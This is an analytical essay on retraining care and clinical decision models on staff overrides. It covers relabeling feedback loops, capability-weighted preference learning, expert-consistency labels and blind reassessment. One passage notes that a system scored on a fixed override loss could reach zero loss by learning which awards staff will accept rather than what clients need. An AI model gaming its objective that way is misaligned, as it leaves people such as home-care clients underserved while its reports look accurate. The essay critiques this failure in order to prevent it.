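Instead of reassessing more people, an agency could retrain its model on whatever staff decided. The simplest method is relabeling, which makes the final figure on each file the new label, whether or not anyone changed it. Suppose a large group of clients with similar forms each need 20 hours of home care a week, and the model gives them 14. Staff override 30% of the cases and close two thirds of the gap each time, which brings those clients to 18 hours. The average final decision is

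0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 18 = 15.2 hours

A model retrained on these decisions will predict 15.2. If staff behave the same way in the next round, they raise 30% of cases to 18.4 hours, and the average becomes 16.16. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap (30% of two thirds), so the shortfall after n rounds is

6 × 0.8ⁿ hours

That is progress, but it's slow. An agency that retrained once a year would still be about 0.6 hours short after ten years.

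The estimate approaches 20 only if staff keep correcting smaller and smaller gaps. If they correct only gaps of at least 4 hours, they will correct the first model's gap of 6 hours and the second's of 4.8, but not the third's of 3.84. From then on, every final decision matches the model's output, so the estimate stays 3.84 hours below need and the log contains no overrides to suggest a problem. If staff believed 17 hours was enough, the estimate would not rise above 17, however diligently they corrected it.

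Training only on the overridden cases would be faster, because the new model would immediately predict 18 hours. But the log doesn't record whether the 70% of people whose predictions staff didn't override also needed more. If they needed only 14 hours and the other 30% needed 20, the new model would overestimate need by an average of 2.2 hours.

Relabeling also trains the model on its own output, which makes up 70% of the labels here. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that this kind of retraining can make image and language models more useful while amplifying their biases. In the home-care example, the bias shrinks because staff overrides counteract it.

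Later events are no safer as labels. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a score already guides interventions, it changes the outcomes that its next version is trained on. Intensive care hid the danger to pneumonia patients with asthma in much the same way.

### Overrides as preferences

A more ambitious proposal uses the reasons behind overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares an override to the feedback that developers use to train chatbots, in which people choose the better of two answers and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. A clinician who replaces a recommendation also chooses between two options, but has professional training and a real patient whose later health can be checked.

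The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. Software recommends that the primary care clinician start a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. One experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a heart specialist instead. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of all recommendations, accepts this one too. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the first clinician's decision provides much evidence about whether the drug is right.

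Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides into five types. The last column applies each type to home care.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | What the system should update | Home-care example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the record lacks | The information it collects | Ruth's daughter is moving away |
| Judgment | Has the same facts but disagrees | The reward model | 14 hours is too few after a stroke |
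| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; drop the case | No carer is free on Sundays |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | Its record of local rules | A panel caps awards at 12 hours |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | Its estimate of the clinician's skill | The assessor has never arranged night care |

This sorting could keep a model from treating a shortage of services as lower need among clients. If an assessor cuts 20 hours to 12 because of the panel's cap, the cut should change the record of local rules, not the estimate of need. But clinicians don't usually label their overrides, so software has to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, their colleagues' decisions and any reason they gave. If an assessor has stopped asking for more than 12 hours because of the cap, their requests will look like judgments about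 need.

For a recommendation r and the clinician's alternative a′, the preference formula is

probability of preferring a′ = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ × κ

R is the value of an action, given the patient's state (s) and the payment contract and organization (c). κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. For example, if β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2, a clinician with a capability of 0.9 has a 91% chance of preferring an action whose value is one unit higher. At a capability of 0.2, the chance is 71%.

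### Learning about patients and clinicians together

R and κ are both unknown at the start, so the system alternates between estimating each one. It first holds the reward model fixed and rates each clinician by how well the model predicts that clinician's decisions. It then holds the ratings fixed and updates the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with higher ratings.

This is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct recommendations because many clinicians find them hard to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of about 0.2 in treating heart failure, and they refer patients instead of starting the drug. A model that counts every clinician equally rates referral as the better choice. Similarly, if most home care assessors turned down night visits because they didn't know how to arrange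 them, a model could stop suggesting them for people who need them.

Whether the weighting fixes this depends on numbers that the paper leaves open. Capability enters the training twice, once in the formula and once as a weight on each record, so if the model begins with no preference, each clinician pulls it with a strength proportional to β². If the other 15 clinicians have a capability of 0.9 and start the drug, the two sides compare as follows:

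| Weighting | 35 clinicians against | 15 clinicians in favor | Initial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for everyone | 35 | 15 | Against the drug |
| β = 1 + 0.5κ | 42 | 32 | Against the drug |
| β = 0.5 + 2κ | 28 | 79 | For the drug |

The formula assumes that less capable clinicians decide more randomly, but nervous clinicians all tend toward referral. Their decisions therefore don't cancel out, and with only a mild weighting, the majority still determines the result.

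A larger problem is that an assessor's capability rating partly measures agreement with the model. Suppose a model recommends 14 hours of care for some clients. Most assessors accept that figure, but one who understands need better keeps raising it to 20. The model predicts that assessor's decisions badly, so it rates the assessor's capability as low and gives less weight to the corrections that would most improve its estimates.

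Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity. They propose testing the finished reward model against patients' later health and rejecting it if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes. They also warn that the weighting will amplify any bias the most capable clinicians share. The outcome test is a sensible safeguard, but it requires careful causal analysis and could miss slow decline, which insurance and hospital records capture poorly.

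### Whether payment decides the value of the signal

Singh and colleagues argue that systems working under badly designed payment contracts will collect misleading overrides "regardless of how sophisticated their learning machinery is." Under fee-for-service, a clinic earns money from each visit or procedure, so referring the heart patient brings in revenue and spares the clinician some risk. Singh and colleagues favor contracts that pay for results, and their clearest example is the US government's ACCESS model, which pays when a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year.

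Incentives probably affect the quality of overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding them selectively when past data were limited or conditions uncertain. It also reports that overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had badly aligned incentives. Retail forecasting is very different from assessing care needs, but an assessor whose manager praises low spending is in a similar position.

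The paper goes too far in calling the right contract a necessary condition. County hotline workers in Allegheny noticed many scores that were too low, and the study gives no indication that an outcome-based contract made them do it. Such a contract is also not enough. In one of the paper's own examples of failure, an organization has a value-based contract, one of a broad family meant to reward results instead of the number of services, and has trained its clinicians to refer fewer patients to heart specialists. The model learns to recommend fewer referrals, so clinicians have fewer chances to correct it. Override rates stay low throughout, while the patients who needed a specialist get worse without anyone tracing the cause.

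Payment targets also cover only part of what people need. A contract that pays for controlled blood pressure doesn't reward anyone for noticing that Ruth can't reach the toilet at night. A contract can also reward the right results but provide too little money to achieve them.

The claim is hard to test with the paper's own deployment. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians rarely treat two similar patients differently because of their insurance. Payment works more slowly, by affecting which skills clinicians learn and which services an organization builds, so its effects are hard to separate from those of capability. Separating them requires several organizations with different contracts, but the framework came from work on one platform, which operated under the kind of contract the paper recommends. Singh and colleagues report no validation results and say that validation is under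 way. Their estimate that 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months is illustrative and counts acceptances as well as overrides.

Putting the contract inside R creates another problem for care agencies. The best action may reasonably depend on what an organization can pay for or provide, but Ruth needs 20 hours whichever insurer she has. A system that learned only the best action under each contract could recommend 12 hours under one and 18 under another without representing her need for 20 anywhere.

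### Scoring every override as an error

A much simpler system shows what the five types are meant to avoid. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, designed software that recommends whether to remove faulty equipment from a data center's network. Each response from an engineer has a fixed loss, which the system tries to reduce:

| Engineer's response | Loss |
|---|---|
| Overrides the recommendation | 1 |
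| Is neutral | 0.5 |
| Skips the decision | Between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Approves | 0 |

After each response, the system moves its confidence score for that situation toward 1 for an approval or 0 for an override. With a learning rate of 0.1, one override lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.72. This method is quick and easy to inspect. It suits work where engineers usually want the same thing and can soon see whether the network recovered.

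The loss doesn't reflect the direction or size of an override. If the system gave Ruth 14 hours, the loss would be 1 whether an assessor raised the award to 20 because she needed it or cut it to 10 because the budget had run out. If the assessor approved 14 hours to save time, the loss would be 0. The system could therefore reach zero loss by learning which awards staff will accept.

In Gaikwad and Doke's simulations, loss fell consistently when the system learned from overrides. But the simulated engineers responded, with some noise, to how far the system's score was from a known right answer. In care, it is still unclear whether staff responses follow the right answer at all.

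### Agreement among experts

Another approach trusts staff only where they agree with one another. Each case usually has one assessor, so the agreement has to be inferred. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model to predict experts' past decisions and pick out the cases where it is at least 95% sure. They then check how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and discard cases that depend on one or two people. The new label is

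experts' decision, where they appear to agree

recorded outcome, everywhere else

The method can detect needs that an outcome label leaves out. The researchers tested it on 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline from 2010 to 2014, before workers had a risk score that could influence their decisions. A model trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home did poorly at finding families who went on to receive services, or whose reports investigators confirmed. Adding the workers' consistent decisions made the model considerably better at finding those families and left it about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could check the results only for families the county had investigated.

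They also ran simulations using the vital signs of real emergency patients. In these, the model's usual label was hospital admission, but older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. Each figure below is the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't.

| How the 20 simulated experts behaved | Trained on admissions only | Trained on the combined label |
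|---|---|---|
| Judged most patients well and guessed about the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turned away 80% of the women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still worked when only some experts had a bias, or when all of them had it but did not always act on it. It failed when every expert followed the same rule every time, because it treated the rule as expertise.

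A shared budget habit can be that kind of rule. If every assessor in an agency gives 12 hours to people who need 20, they agree almost perfectly, and the method will adopt 12 as the label with high confidence. It may even discard a recorded outcome, such as a serious fall, that pointed to the shortfall. De-Arteaga and colleagues name exclusionary policies as one source of false agreement and say that past decisions alone can't distinguish false agreement from expertise. They suggest checking whether the new label changes the gap in selection between groups. That gap changed greatly in the last simulation, but it might not change at all if assessors habitually gave everyone 60% of what they need.

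Agreement among assessors would be stronger evidence if some of them came from a well-funded service. The paper also allows the system to learn from agreement in only one direction. A care agency could accept its assessors' agreement that someone needs help but not their agreement that someone doesn't, because tight budgets make refusals less trustworthy. This would be risky where staff tend to overestimate need, as triage nurses often do.

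### Predicting what workers will change

The best field evidence on building overrides into an algorithm comes from warehouses. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software chose a box for each order and generated instructions for filling it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated, or the workers were unable or unwilling to follow them exactly.

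The researchers built a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box, and had the software prescribe the larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the new software targeted, it cut the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra material used in larger boxes.

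The experiment is a good argument for treating overrides as predictable behavior and for testing changes by random assignment. It also measured success by packing time, which didn't depend on workers' agreement and would have risen if the new instructions had been worse for the packers.

Applying the method to care unchanged could do harm. Suppose assessors in a poor district regularly cut recommendations from 20 hours of care to 12. Software that learned to recommend 12 from the start would be overridden less often and save assessors time, but it would also build the district's shortage of care into its recommendations. Unlike a packer, who soon finds out whether the items fit in the box, an assessor may never learn that 12 hours was too few.

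It is safer to use such predictions to choose which cases to review. *Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage* similarly uses data from one service in Japan to predict where telephone triage rated patients as less urgent than they were. The service can then find the factors involved and revise the related parts of its protocol first. A home-care agency could send a second assessor wherever its model predicts a large change in either direction.

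### Trials in care

There is no known field trial in which a care or benefits agency retrained a model on staff overrides and then measured whether it still underestimated need. The closest known study is of Patchs, an online system that patients in England use to contact their family doctor's practice. Its optional AI feature suggests how urgent each request is. The developers intended it to learn from doctors' decisions, according to PATCHS's *FAQ*.

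The University of Manchester's registration for the study, *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, describes a four-year plan covering an estimated 226,821 patients. Researchers will build new models from practices' past data and run the best ones in the background at practices that have the AI switched off. They will then install them at practices that already use the AI and measure how often staff and patients agree. Tundra Space, which lists clinical trials, gives July 2029 as the completion date.

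The background stage is a strong part of the design because staff can't see the software's suggestions, as in Ontario's trial. If agreement is much higher at the practices where staff can see the same model's suggestions, the model may be influencing them, although the two sets of practices may differ in other ways. But the study mainly tests whether AI can replicate clinicians' triage decisions, so a good result, like the agreement in Ontario, wouldn't show whether those decisions match patients' needs.

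A related trial randomly assigns practices to start using the existing AI immediately or a year later. University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) describes the trial's main measure as the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late, where practice staff define what counts as urgent. Faster responses would benefit patients, but the measure can't detect urgency that staff and software both missed, because a request that staff wrongly considered routine would not enter the calculation.

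### A design for learning from staff

An agency can get better training data mainly by having assessors record how many hours a person needs, by a written standard, before they see the model's estimate. After seeing it, they can record a second figure, and the difference between the two shows how much the estimate influenced them. The award goes in a separate field.

Ruth's file might then look like this:

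| Record | Ruth's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's estimate before seeing the model's | 17 hours | Training label, after correction |
| Model's estimate | 14 hours | Compare with the other figures |
| Assessor's estimate afterward | 16 hours | Measure the model's influence |
| Direction and reason | Up; falls at night, which the form doesn't ask about | Improve the form |
| Blind reassessment, if selected | 20 hours | Correct the other labels; test the model |
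| Award | 12 hours | Show the effect of the budget |
| Hours delivered | 10 hours | Show shortages of carers |
| Later events | Fall in March | Check for harm |

The reasons for an override can follow Singh and colleagues' five types, with a separate option for budget limits. Staff should give a reason whether they lower or raise an estimate, and both should take equal effort. Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of extra input is too much in a clinic that handles dozens of recommendations an hour, so they suggest one or two clicks. A home-care assessor who spends an hour or more with each client has time for slightly more.

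Recording a judgment first removes the model's influence but not an assessor's habits. That is the job of blind reassessment, which the agency should carry out on a random sample of everyone the model scored. For each band of model scores, the agency finds the average gap between the blind assessors' figures and the staff's first estimates, then adds that gap to the estimates for everyone else in the band. Suppose a sample of 390 people, 130 in each band, gives these results:

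| Model's estimate | Staff's average first estimate | Blind assessors' average | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 hours | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 to 20 hours | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Over 20 hours | 22 | 28 | +6 |

Ruth's first estimate of 17 would become a label of 20. If the gaps within each band have a standard deviation of 6 hours, each correction has a margin of error of about one hour, so the half-hour correction in the top row could be due to chance. If staff had been too generous, the corrections would have been negative.

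Correcting the labels with a blind sample avoids the problem in the relabeling example. Staff there stopped correcting the model when it was 3.84 hours short, but a blind sample would find that gap even if no one had overridden a case. A heavier penalty for underestimates would be a poor substitute, because it can only move the model toward higher figures that staff have already recorded. The corrections make labels right on average within each band, not for every individual, and they depend on the blind assessors' standard. The agency also needs a fresh sample before each retraining, because staff habits change.

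The agency should use later events to check the model rather than to train it, and should compare those events with both the hours people were awarded and the hours they received. It should also look at what the model has stopped recommending. If the model almost never suggests night care any more, the agency can have assessors consider it for a few randomly chosen clients, so that it can still find out if the model is wrong.

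Agencies may find it hardest to accept recording need separately from funding. A file that shows a need for 20 hours and an award of 12 is awkward for managers, and a client could use it in an appeal. Assessors may also inflate their first estimates if they think a higher figure will win a larger award. Blind reassessment can detect this, but only if the second assessors have no influence over awards.

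Before adopting the retrained model everywhere, the agency could test it in a trial, which seems not to have been done yet. It would randomly assign offices to the old or the new model, then blindly reassess a random sample of clients in both groups and keep those reassessments out of the training data. The main result would be each model's average signed error, overall and within each band of scores. Both groups should use the same rule for turning estimated need into awards until the trial ends, so that a change in funding isn't mistaken for an effect of the model.
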